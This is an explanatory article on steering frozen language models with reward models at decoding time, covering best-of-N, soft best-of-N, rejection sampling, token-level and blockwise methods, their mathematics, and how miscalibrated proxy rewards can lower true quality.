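# Steering frozen language models with reward models at decoding time, and the effects of miscalibrated rewards

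## What does it mean to steer a frozen language model with a reward model?

Decoding-time alignment is a family of methods for improving a language model's answers without changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which text it tends to produce. Developers usually make a model more helpful or less harmful by training it further, which changes the weights. Decoding-time methods instead use a second model, the reward model, to score possible outputs as the language model generates text piece by piece. The decoder, the procedure that turns the language model's probabilities into text, favours outputs with high scores. Researchers also call this approach inference-time or test-time alignment, and they call the unchanged language model the frozen model or base model.

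The reasons for leaving the weights alone are mostly practical. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li et al., 2025) points out that further training can overwrite knowledge the model already has and requires curated data and a lot of computing. Companies that sell access to proprietary models such as GPT-4 also keep the weights private. Steering does not always solve this problem, because methods that act during generation often need the model's internal values, which a closed service may not provide (Pan, Li et al., 2025).

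### Generating text one token at a time

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 20,000 entries. Given a prompt x and the unfinished answer so far (the prefix), the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit to get a weight, then dividing each weight by the total. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 would get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its weight by e, or about 2.7, before the division. Much of steering consists of additions like this.

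The decoder picks a token, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer y gives the probability of the whole answer, written π_ref(y|x). Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that this factorisation makes it easy to compute the probability of any given answer and to draw new ones. Finding the answers that deserve a high score is harder, because the model has no index of them.

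### Learning a reward from pairs of answers

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r(x,y). Nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer, so developers fit the reward model to human choices. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Most reward models then rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that people choose one answer over another depends only on the gap between the two scores:

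P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people choose the higher-scored answer, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of this loss over all pairs of a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

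loss = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

A pair of answers with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so confident errors add the most to the loss.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built reward models this way at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They took a language model that could already summarise Reddit posts, added an output layer that returns one number, and trained it on comparisons between summaries, of which they released about 65,000. The loss involves only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and they set it so that the human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average. The gap between two scores is the log odds that people choose one answer over the other. Its size matters for steering, which exponentiates it.

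### The objective and its ideal solution

One could simply look for the answer with the highest score. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, explain the danger: a decoder that only maximises reward can concentrate on unnatural text that happens to score well. Most methods therefore balance the reward against a penalty for moving away from the base model. They look for the distribution over answers, π, that maximises

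(average of r(x,y) under π) − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as π puts more weight on answers that the base model would rarely produce. Stiennon and colleagues used the same penalty in training, both to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

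The number λ is the steering strength. At λ = 0 the base model is unchanged, and a large λ lets the reward dominate. Papers write this strength differently. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, multiply the reward by β, while Liu and colleagues divide by it, so a large β means strong steering in the first paper and weak steering in the second.

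The best distribution has an exact formula. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising model output, contains a short derivation. For a fixed prompt, set the derivative of the objective with respect to each answer's probability to zero, with a multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1. What remains is that log π must equal log π_ref plus λ times the reward, up to a constant. The objective is strictly concave, so there is only one such maximum:

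π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(λ r(x,y)) / Z(x)

This is the tilted distribution. Each answer keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, which brings the total back to 1. Suppose that a prompt had only two possible answers and that λ is 2:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
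| Reward | 0 | 1 |
| exp(2 × reward) | 1 | 7.39 |
| Product | 0.70 | 2.22 |
| Steered probability | 24% | 76% |

The probability of answer B rises from 30% to 76%. Always returning B would raise the average reward from 0.76 to 1, but the increase in the penalty would outweigh that gain. The objective is about 0.54 for the tilted distribution, 0.40 for always returning B and 0.30 for the base model. With λ = 5, the probability of B would reach about 98%.

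### Why every method is an approximation

The sum Z(x) runs over every possible answer, so it is easy to compute when there are only two answers but not for real text. A vocabulary of 20,000 tokens allows more than 10^550 answers of 128 tokens, too many for any computer to score. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) notes that there is no direct way to sample exactly from the tilted distribution, except in the special case of sampling a single token.

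That special case suggests a shortcut of tilting the next-token probabilities at each position, where the sum covers only the vocabulary. The result generally differs from the tilted distribution over whole answers, so *PoEM* (2026), which describes a method for combining several models' token probabilities, treats its own token-by-token decoder as an approximation. An exact decoder would multiply each token's base probability by the average of exp(λr) over all the ways the base model might finish the answer after that token. A token that looks harmless may lead mostly to poor endings, and its own score need not reflect that.

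Fine-tuning deals with the problem by building an approximation into the model's weights. Liu and colleagues explain that developers restrict the search to distributions that a neural network can represent and adjust the network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against the reward. The objective can be rearranged into a constant minus the KL divergence from π to the tilted distribution, divided by λ, so a model that does well on the objective is close to the tilted distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves this equivalence. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for a model of 6.7 billion parameters. After training, generating an answer takes no more computation than before, but a new reward model or a new λ normally requires another training run.

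Decoding-time methods have the same target, but they do the computation while generating each answer rather than during training. Users can replace the reward model or change λ between prompts, but each answer requires extra samples, extra scoring or both.

### Where the decoder can intervene

A decoder can apply the reward to whole answers, to blocks of text or to single tokens. The standard method for whole answers is best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. For single tokens, the decoder adds the weighted reward to the log-probability of each candidate next token.

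A recent decoder by Wang and colleagues steers by blocks. It samples four answers from the base model and starts from the one with the highest score. It then cuts that answer at a randomly chosen block boundary, has the base model write a new ending, and scores the result. The new version always replaces the old one if it scores higher, and otherwise replaces it with probability exp(−λ × the drop), which is about 14% for λ = 2 and a drop of one unit. The procedure never needs Z(x), because comparing two answers involves only a ratio, in which Z(x) cancels. With enough steps, the chain of replacements converges to the tilted distribution, but in practice the decoder stops after a limited number.

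On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, this raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 8.8 to 44.5. The gain was large in large part because Qwen3-8B-Base has had no training in following instructions and often continues a prompt as if it were ordinary text, which gave the steering an obvious fault to correct. A model that already answers questions would probably gain less.

Methods that select among samples are also limited by what the base model produces. If it hardly ever produces a good candidate, the reward model rarely has a good one to pick. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) identifies this as a fundamental limitation.

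### Origins

The first steering methods aimed at attributes such as topic, sentiment or toxicity. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) attached small classifiers to a frozen 345-million-parameter GPT-2 and used their gradients to shift the model's internal activations at every token. The strength of the steering was adjustable, but without a KL term the text soon drifted into nonsense that still satisfied the classifier. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) replaced the gradients with a small language model that could generate text with or without the attribute, and applied Bayes' rule to the two sets of probabilities to reweight every possible next token. This took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.1 for the gradient method. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have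 the attribute, and multiplied the base model's token probabilities by that prediction. In a test on completing Shakespeare's couplets, 44% of the steered lines had the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the base model.

Reward models based on human preferences came from a separate line of work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already combined such a model with a KL penalty, but used them for training. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-N on summaries, and Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, used it to answer questions by browsing the web. They compared two methods with a single answer from their largest model trained only to imitate human demonstrations. People preferred the best of 64 answers from that model 68% of the time, and answers from reinforcement learning against the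 same reward model 58% of the time. The two lines of work came together in 2023. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, used a small reward model to rescale the probabilities of the most likely tokens by an exponential factor. This added about 3% to the computation for a language model of 65 billion parameters, though their rewards still measured toxicity and sentiment. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) used a learned scorer for prefixes to pursue the KL-regularised objective directly. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, then applied a reward model trained on human preference pairs at every token, and presented "decoding-time alignment" as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

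### Proxy reward and true reward

In all of these methods, the decoder uses only the reward model's score, the proxy reward. It has no access to the true reward, which is the actual answer quality that people want. The two only partly agree. The reward model of Khanov and colleagues gave the higher score to the answer that people had chosen in about 75% of the test pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from the people, since even the researchers in the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Some also comes from errors in the reward model, and the formula for the tilted distribution treats a wrong score exactly like a right one. If answer B in the example had earned its extra point merely by being longer, it would still appear 76% of the time.

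To test the effect of optimising more strongly for the reward model's score, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. The KL penalty limits how far the output can move from the original model's, but it does not correct the score.

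The same gap affects how one should read published results. Khanov and colleagues report that steering raised the average reward by 19.56%, as measured by the same reward model that did the steering. The method is designed to raise this reward, so the increase shows that the decoder works but provides little evidence about quality. A more informative test used GPT-4 as a judge in place of people. It rated the steered answer better than or equal to the ordinary one in 64.33% of comparisons, so the unsteered answer won more than a third of the time.

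## How does picking the best of several complete answers work?

Best-of-N is the simplest way to apply a reward model to a frozen language model, because it acts only on finished answers. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample N answers to the prompt independently from the base model.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the others.

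With N = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and a larger N means stronger steering. The method needs only samples and their scores, not the base model's logits, so it also works with a closed model behind a commercial API if the user can request several answers and has a reward model to score them.

### How high the winner ranks

We can rank each answer to a prompt by the probability that another answer from the base model would score lower. If no two answers ever tie, the ranks of sampled answers are uniformly distributed. The best of N sampled answers ranks below some value u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N, so its expected rank is N/(N+1).

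The answer that best-of-N picks outscores one further answer from the base model with probability N/(N + 1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a counting argument. If we draw N + 1 answers, set one aside as the opponent and give the rest to best-of-N, each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score. The opponent therefore wins with probability 1/(N + 1).

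| N | Expected rank of the winner | KL divergence from the base model, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

Ties lower the win rate, so in general N/(N+1) is an upper limit. If the base model has only two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, the best of N answers wins only about 75% of comparisons with a single base-model answer even when N is very large, counting ties as half, because the single answer is also good half the time.

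The best of 64 answers should beat a single answer about 98% of the time by the reward model's own scores, but people in the WebGPT experiment preferred it only 68% of the time.

### Why the KL divergence grows slowly

The last column of the table comes from the formula for the KL divergence, ln N − (N−1)/N. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer with rank u by about N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-N returns, which is ln N plus (N−1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/N for the best of N uniform ranks, which gives the formula.

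The factor is N at the top of the ranking, where u = 1. No answer can become more than N times as likely as before, so the KL divergence cannot exceed ln N. But the compute needed to generate and score answers is proportional to N. Going from 64 answers to 128 doubles the compute and adds only 0.69 to the KL divergence, and reaching a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 answers. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, put the usual range at 4 to 128 answers, but note that matching the best fine-tuning methods may take between 1,000 and 60,000.

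The reward grows even more slowly than the KL divergence. Mroueh and Nitsure show in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the gain in reward is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, as long as extreme scores are about as rare as in a bell curve. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 answers averages 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 averages 1.8, and the best of 64 averages 2.3.

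Several earlier papers, including the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula is exact in the idealised case where samples never tie, and nearly exact when the base model is unlikely to repeat an answer among the N samples, as is typical of long, open-ended answers. It is much too high when a few answers hold most of the probability. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model answering "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already far too high at around 20 samples. Published curves that rely on the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-N moves from the base model.

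### Soft best-of-N

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score does not change which answer it picks. The tilted distribution depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so best-of-N does not sample from it. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the distribution of best-of-N answers comes close to the tilted distribution if N grows exponentially with answer length. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that the two can differ a lot for a fixed N.

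Soft best-of-N fixes this by changing the last step. It samples and scores N answers as before, but then picks one at random, choosing answer i with probability

exp(λ r_i) / (exp(λ r_1) + … + exp(λ r_N))

Suppose four answers have scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. The method returns the top answer 58% of the time with λ = 1 and 94% of the time with λ = 3. As λ goes to zero, every answer becomes equally likely to be returned, which amounts to drawing a single answer from the base model. As λ goes to infinity, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes an equivalent procedure, which adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution, divided by λ, to each score and returns the answer with the highest total.

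As N grows with λ fixed, soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution. In the earlier example with two possible answers and λ = 2, this distribution gives answer B a probability of 76%.

| N | Best-of-N returns B | Soft best-of-N returns B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 61% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 73% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 75% |

Best-of-N happens to match the target at N = 4 and overshoots it at larger N. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) points out that, in general, drawing more samples changes the target distribution of best-of-N, whereas it brings a sampler with a fixed target closer to that target. This matters when the reward model is imperfect, because true quality can fall as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing N from a Poisson distribution, which makes the output distribution very close to the tilted distribution if the scores are uniformly distributed.

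Strong steering needs many more samples. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and soft best-of-N is at most sinh²(λ/2)/N. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes 14 samples for λ = 2 but about 55,000 for λ = 10. With a large λ, the tilted distribution puts nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring answer, and the method can return that answer only if it is among the samples.

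How much this matters depends on the measure of success. In a three-answer example, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-N and the tilted distribution could give the answers quite different probabilities and still have almost the same win rate at a given KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* measured the average score in a different three-answer example and found that best-of-N fell clearly short of the optimum until N reached about 50.

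### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling can sample exactly from the tilted distribution, but the number of draws it needs is unpredictable. It requires an upper limit r_max on the score. The decoder draws an answer from the base model, accepts it with probability exp(λ(r − r_max)), and draws another if it rejects it. In the two-answer example, it always accepts B and accepts A 13.5% of the time. B then makes up 76% of the accepted answers, which is its share under the tilted distribution.

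That example needs only 2.5 draws on average. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that the share of accepted answers is the average of exp(λ(r − r_max)) over the base model's answers, which can be tiny. If λ is 2 and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 4 points below r_max, the decoder needs about 400 draws per answer. Most reward models have no natural maximum score, so users must guess r_max. Setting it one point too high multiplies the number of draws by 7.4, and setting it too low makes the result inexact. *Q-Probe* (2024) presents soft best-of-N as an approximation that avoids an open-ended wait by drawing a fixed number of samples, which can run in parallel.

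*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that many papers call best-of-N "rejection sampling". That name also refers to a simpler procedure, which keeps drawing answers until one scores above a set threshold. Beirami and colleagues compared the two. If 16% of the base model's answers pass the threshold, the simpler procedure needs about 6 draws on average and beats a single base answer 92% of the time. Best-of-16 has the same KL divergence from the base model and a win rate of 94%, but it always needs 16 draws. Best-of-N therefore gets more reward than the threshold procedure at a given KL divergence, but less for a given amount of computation.

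### Good answers that the base model rarely writes

All of these methods need the base model to write a good answer, a requirement that *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) calls coverage. If one answer in a thousand is good, 16 samples have a 1.6% chance of containing a good one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 samples.

Poor coverage also makes scoring errors more harmful. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a lower bound on this harm for any method that works by sampling and scoring. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers, and let p be the ideal answer's probability under the base model. In the worst case, the expected true reward falls short of the ideal by at least ε/(4√p). With an error of 0.1 and a probability of 1%, the shortfall is 0.25, on a scale where true rewards run from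 0 to 1 or more. Drawing more samples does not remove this limit, because a reward model with a small average error can still make large errors on rare answers.

### Stopping weak drafts early

Best-of-N finishes every answer, even those that start badly. Sun and colleagues proposed Speculative Rejection, which abandons weak drafts partway. An answer takes up more GPU memory as it gets longer, so most of the memory is idle at the start. Speculative Rejection uses this spare memory to begin with far more answers than the GPU could finish. When memory is about to run out, it scores the unfinished drafts, drops a fixed share of them (half, for example) and continues with the rest. It repeats this until the remaining answers are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

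The method relies on early scores predicting final ones. In one example, the researchers generated 1,000 answers with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each after 256 tokens. Dropping every answer whose score at that point was below the eventual winner's would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens. That figure is idealized because the winner's early score isn't known in advance. A real decoder can drop the best answer by mistake, particularly since reward models are normally trained on complete answers.

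With the base version of Llama-3-8B, Speculative Rejection on one GPU reached rewards for which best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs. Part of the speed-up may come from better engineering, as the best-of-N runs used a standard library function rather than the researchers' own optimised system. The researchers also had GPT-4-Turbo compare both methods' answers with the best of 120. Averaged over three language models, Speculative Rejection won 66% of comparisons and best-of-3840 won 63%. But with Mistral-7B, best-of-3840 did better, by 76% to 69%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, best-of-3840 won only 53% of the time despite using 32 times as many samples as the best of 120.

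*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) applies the same idea to reasoning problems, using a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The method scores each step after its first few tokens, keeps the most promising candidates and branches each into several continuations.

### Choosing the number of samples as one goes

Another way to save computation is to stop sampling once a good enough answer turns up. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies a penalty for each answer generated. The best rule is then to stop when the highest score so far reaches the level at which the expected gain from one more answer equals the penalty for generating it. Typical scores vary widely between prompts, so the decoder estimates that level from the scores so far. In tests on 200 prompts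 with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this method matched the quality of a fixed N with 15–35% fewer answers, though quality was again measured by the reward model's score.

Drawing answers one at a time is slow, however, because a server can generate many at once. *AdaBoN* (2025) instead uses two rounds and allocates the second round's samples to the prompts where they seem most useful. With budgets of 80 to 160 answers per prompt, it usually beat dividing the samples equally among prompts. The method only helps when there is a batch of prompts to process.

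Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, designed a two-round method for single prompts and tested it in simulations with scored answers from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even a perfect rule that draws one answer at a time and knows the distribution of scores can save at most 1/2 − 1/(2N) of the samples, or 48.75% for N = 40. Their method saved 10.1%. When they also counted waiting time, the saving fell to 0.5% or less if the server took no longer to generate larger batches. It reached 28% in the most favourable case, in which waiting time was weighted heavily and grew in proportion to batch size.

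## How can a reward model steer a text while it is being written?

Best-of-N uses the reward only once an answer is finished. A decoder can also use it during generation to favour some continuations over others. In theory, this can reproduce the tilted distribution exactly, one token at a time. But the exact rule depends on a quantity that nobody can compute for real text, so practical methods estimate it. These methods differ in how often they intervene.

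### The exact next-token rule

The tilted distribution gives each complete answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(λ r(x,y)). To find how often its answers begin with a prefix s, we add up these products over all the answers that begin with s. The base model's probability of writing s is a common factor, which leaves an average over the ways the base model might finish the answer:

probability of beginning with s ∝ π_ref(s|x) × E[exp(λr) | s]

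Dividing this expression for "s followed by token v" by the same expression for s alone gives the probability of the next token:

π*(v|s) = π_ref(v|s) × E[exp(λr) | s,v] / E[exp(λr) | s]

The denominator is the same for every candidate token. To put the averages on the same scale as the reward, we can define a value function:

V(s) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λr) | s]

The rule is then to multiply each token's base probability by exp(λV), where V is the value of the prefix with that token added, and to rescale the results to sum to 1. Rescaling requires a sum over only the vocabulary, so the decoder never needs Z(x). If it followed this rule at every position, its answers would be exact samples from the tilted distribution.

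Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, derive the same rule and call exp(λV) the optimal twist function. They show that its value for a prefix is the average of its values for all one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In principle, one could therefore compute it backwards from the rewards of finished answers to the first token, but there are too many possible answers to do this in practice.

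Suppose λ is 1 and two tokens are equally likely. Token A always leads to a reward of 1, while token B leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 50% | 50% |
| Average reward | 1 | 1 |
| Average of exp(reward) | 2.72 | 4.19 |
| V | 1 | 1.43 |
| Steered probability | 39% | 61% |

The rule picks B 61% of the time, even though the average rewards are equal, because steering continues after this token. Once the text contains B, the same rule picks the ending worth 2 about 88% of the time, so B leads to an average reward of 1.76. Stronger steering makes the rule pick B more often, reaching 91% at λ = 3. V approaches the average reward as λ approaches zero, and the highest reward still possible as λ grows.

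*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* uses the average reward as its value function, which would leave A and B at 50% each. This is the best choice if the decoder steers only the current token and the base model writes the rest, but not if the decoder steers the whole answer.

Either kind of value involves an average over all possible endings. One could estimate this average by sampling, but with 10 candidate tokens at each of 128 positions and 20 sampled endings per candidate, a single answer would require 25,600 trial endings. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the lack of access to these future values the key challenge for token-by-token methods. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calls the token-level version of its method a heuristic without an exact guarantee.

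### ARGS: adding the reward at every token

The simplest substitute for V is the reward model's score for the unfinished text. ARGS, the method of Khanov and colleagues, repeats four steps:

1. Run the base model and take the k most probable next tokens.
2. Append each of them to the prefix and score the k results with the reward model.
3. Add w times each score to the base model's log-probability for that token.
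4. Append the token with the highest total to the answer.

A variant samples from the softmax of the totals instead of always choosing the token with the highest total. The weight w has the same role as λ. With w = 1.5, a token with one more point of reward than another gets the higher total even if its base probability is up to about 4.5 times lower.

The main experiment, published in 2024, used a LLaMA-7B model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, ARGS earned an average reward 19.56% higher than greedy decoding did (6.87 against 5.73). GPT-4 compared the two methods on 300 prompts, and ARGS won or tied in 64.33% of the comparisons. Greedy decoding was a weak baseline, since it often produced repetitive text or answered with a needless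 question. Against ordinary top-k sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens, ARGS won or tied in 54.33% of comparisons. Because that figure includes ties, the advantage over ordinary sampling was small at best.

The average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, even though the same reward model both steered and scored the text. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours short-term rewards over the text as a whole. This fits the derivation above, in which a token's weight should depend on how the answer is likely to end. Large values of w also made the text less coherent. Raising k from 10 to 40 made little difference.

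Problems could also appear at the chosen settings. In one published example, the steered answer to a user's question about winter gloves contains seven consecutive sentences that begin "They are also".

### Reward-Augmented Decoding: making each score cheap

Scoring k candidates at every position takes a lot of compute if the reward model has to process the whole text each time. Deng and Raffel avoided this in 2023 with a one-directional reward model, in which the internal representation of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Adding a token leaves the earlier representations unchanged, so the reward model can store them and process only the new token. For 20 candidates at each of 100 positions, it processes 2,000 tokens instead of about 100,000.

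Deng and Raffel's decoder adds β times the reward to the logits of the k most probable tokens, then samples from the softmax. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so steering can change the odds between two of these tokens by at most a factor of e^β. They also trained the reward model to predict the finished text's label from every prefix, whereas ARGS uses a reward model trained on complete answers.

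To reduce toxicity, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on two million comments with human toxicity ratings and used it to steer GPT-2 Large. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, scored them with a separate toxicity classifier, and recorded the highest score. The average of these highest scores was lower than for any other method they tested, including several that retrained the language model. A larger β reduced toxicity further but made the text less fluent.

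The added compute depends on the size of the reward model relative to the language model. The 3% mentioned earlier was for a very large language model, but with GPT-2 Large, decoding took 3.4 times as much compute as usual. Storing representations for every candidate also takes GPU memory. Reward models for general helpfulness are often as large as the language model they steer, so token-by-token scoring takes a lot of compute even with caching.

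### Choosing among blocks of text

Scoring blocks of text instead of single tokens reduces the number of reward-model calls. In the blockwise method in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, the base model writes K continuations of M tokens each. The decoder keeps the one with the highest prefix score and repeats from there. Users can start reading after the first block, whereas best-of-N has to finish all its answers before it shows one.

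The effect of selection can also multiply across blocks, so choosing the best of 6 candidates in each of four blocks can make a text up to 6^4, or 1,296, times as likely as under the base model. Choosing the best of 6 whole answers generates the same number of tokens but can make a text at most 6 times as likely. In an experiment that used answer length as the reward, blockwise selection with K = 6 matched best-of-50 in both length and estimated KL divergence.

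Length is an easy reward to predict from a prefix, and the results for helpfulness and harmlessness were more modest. For these two rewards, steering token by token gave little improvement, while blockwise selection did much better but did not match best-of-N. In tests with blocks of up to 32 tokens, larger blocks gave a better win rate for a given KL divergence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* compared whole-answer and token-level methods using a reward that combined helpfulness with a safety constraint, and it also got its best results from best-of-N.

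### Cascade Reward Sampling

Fixed-length blocks often end in the middle of a phrase, where a score means little. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, instead place the boundaries where the base model is uncertain about the next token. They measure this uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when one token dominates and high when many tokens are about equally likely. Entropy tends to be low within a phrase and to jump at the start of a new one, so the decoder ends a segment when the next token's entropy exceeds a threshold. The researchers recommend a threshold that divides each answer into 5 to 10 segments.

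The decoder then applies a form of rejection sampling. It scores the answer so far, including the new segment, and accepts the segment if the score reaches a target. If the score falls short, the probability of acceptance shrinks exponentially with the shortfall. With the researchers' settings, a score one point below the target gives the segment a 24% chance of being accepted. If the decoder rejects the segment, it samples a new one. The target rises as the answer gets longer. Setting the target below the highest possible score lets the decoder accept segments sooner, but the sampling is no longer exact, as it is in ordinary rejection sampling.

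Li and colleagues compared how much computation several methods need for answers of up to 128 tokens, using LLaMA-7B as the language model and a reward model of similar size. The table lists model passes per answer and GPT-4 ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Unsteered answers averaged 5.26.

| Method | Language-model passes | Reward-model passes | Minutes per 100 answers | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
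| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 | 5.80 |
| ARGS (k = 40) | 128 | 5,120 | 239 | 5.82 |
| TreeBoN, a tree search | 856 | 45 | 96 | 6.05 |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | 833 | 39 | 76 | 6.28 |

ARGS generates each token only once, but scoring takes up the time this saves, so it took about as long as best-of-20. Cascade Reward Sampling took about a third as long and received the highest rating. With Mistral-7B, a stronger model, it raised the average reward from 5.05 to 12.49, but the GPT-4 rating only from 7.05 to 7.65.

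The speed advantage is harder to keep when a server handles several prompts at once, because their segments end at different points. One solution is to end all segments in a batch together, based on average entropy. For Mistral-7B, going from single prompts to batches of four raised the number of language-model passes from 568 to 927 and lowered the GPT-4 rating from 7.66 to 7.48.

### AdaSearch: searching hardest at the start

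*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaSearch, which keeps blocks at a fixed length but varies the number of candidates per block. For four successive blocks, it might generate 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates instead of 3 for each. Both schedules generate 12 candidates in total and keep the highest-scoring one for each block.

The reasoning is that the opening of an answer often settles its direction, for example whether it complies with a harmful request. On 50 prompts, the variance in reward among candidates fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth. Generating more candidates gains little when their scores are similar.

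Quamar and colleagues tested AdaSearch on eight models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On HH-RLHF, AdaSearch beat the unsteered model in 73–80% of comparisons, compared with 62–77% for best-of-30 with the same computing budget. The gap between the two methods was widest for Mistral-7B on grade-school mathematics, where AdaSearch beat the unsteered model 77% of the time and best-of-30 did so 54% of the time. For Pythia-6.9B on the same problems, AdaSearch did slightly worse than best-of-30, and both lost to the unsteered model about four times out of five. The researchers suggest that reward models may be poor at scoring long chains of reasoning.

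These results conflict with the finding in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that blockwise selection falls short of best-of-N on helpfulness. The studies used different models and scorers, and one compared methods at equal compute while the other compared them at equal KL divergence from the base model. Blockwise selection diverges more from the base model per token generated, so it can look better at equal compute than at equal divergence.

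### Tree search

A decoder that keeps only the best block can discard an opening that would have led to a better ending. Tree search reduces this risk by keeping several drafts. In AdaBeam, the tree-search version of AdaSearch, the base model writes several continuations of each draft. The decoder scores the continuations of all drafts together and keeps the highest-scoring ones for the next round. Four drafts with four continuations each would give 16 candidates.

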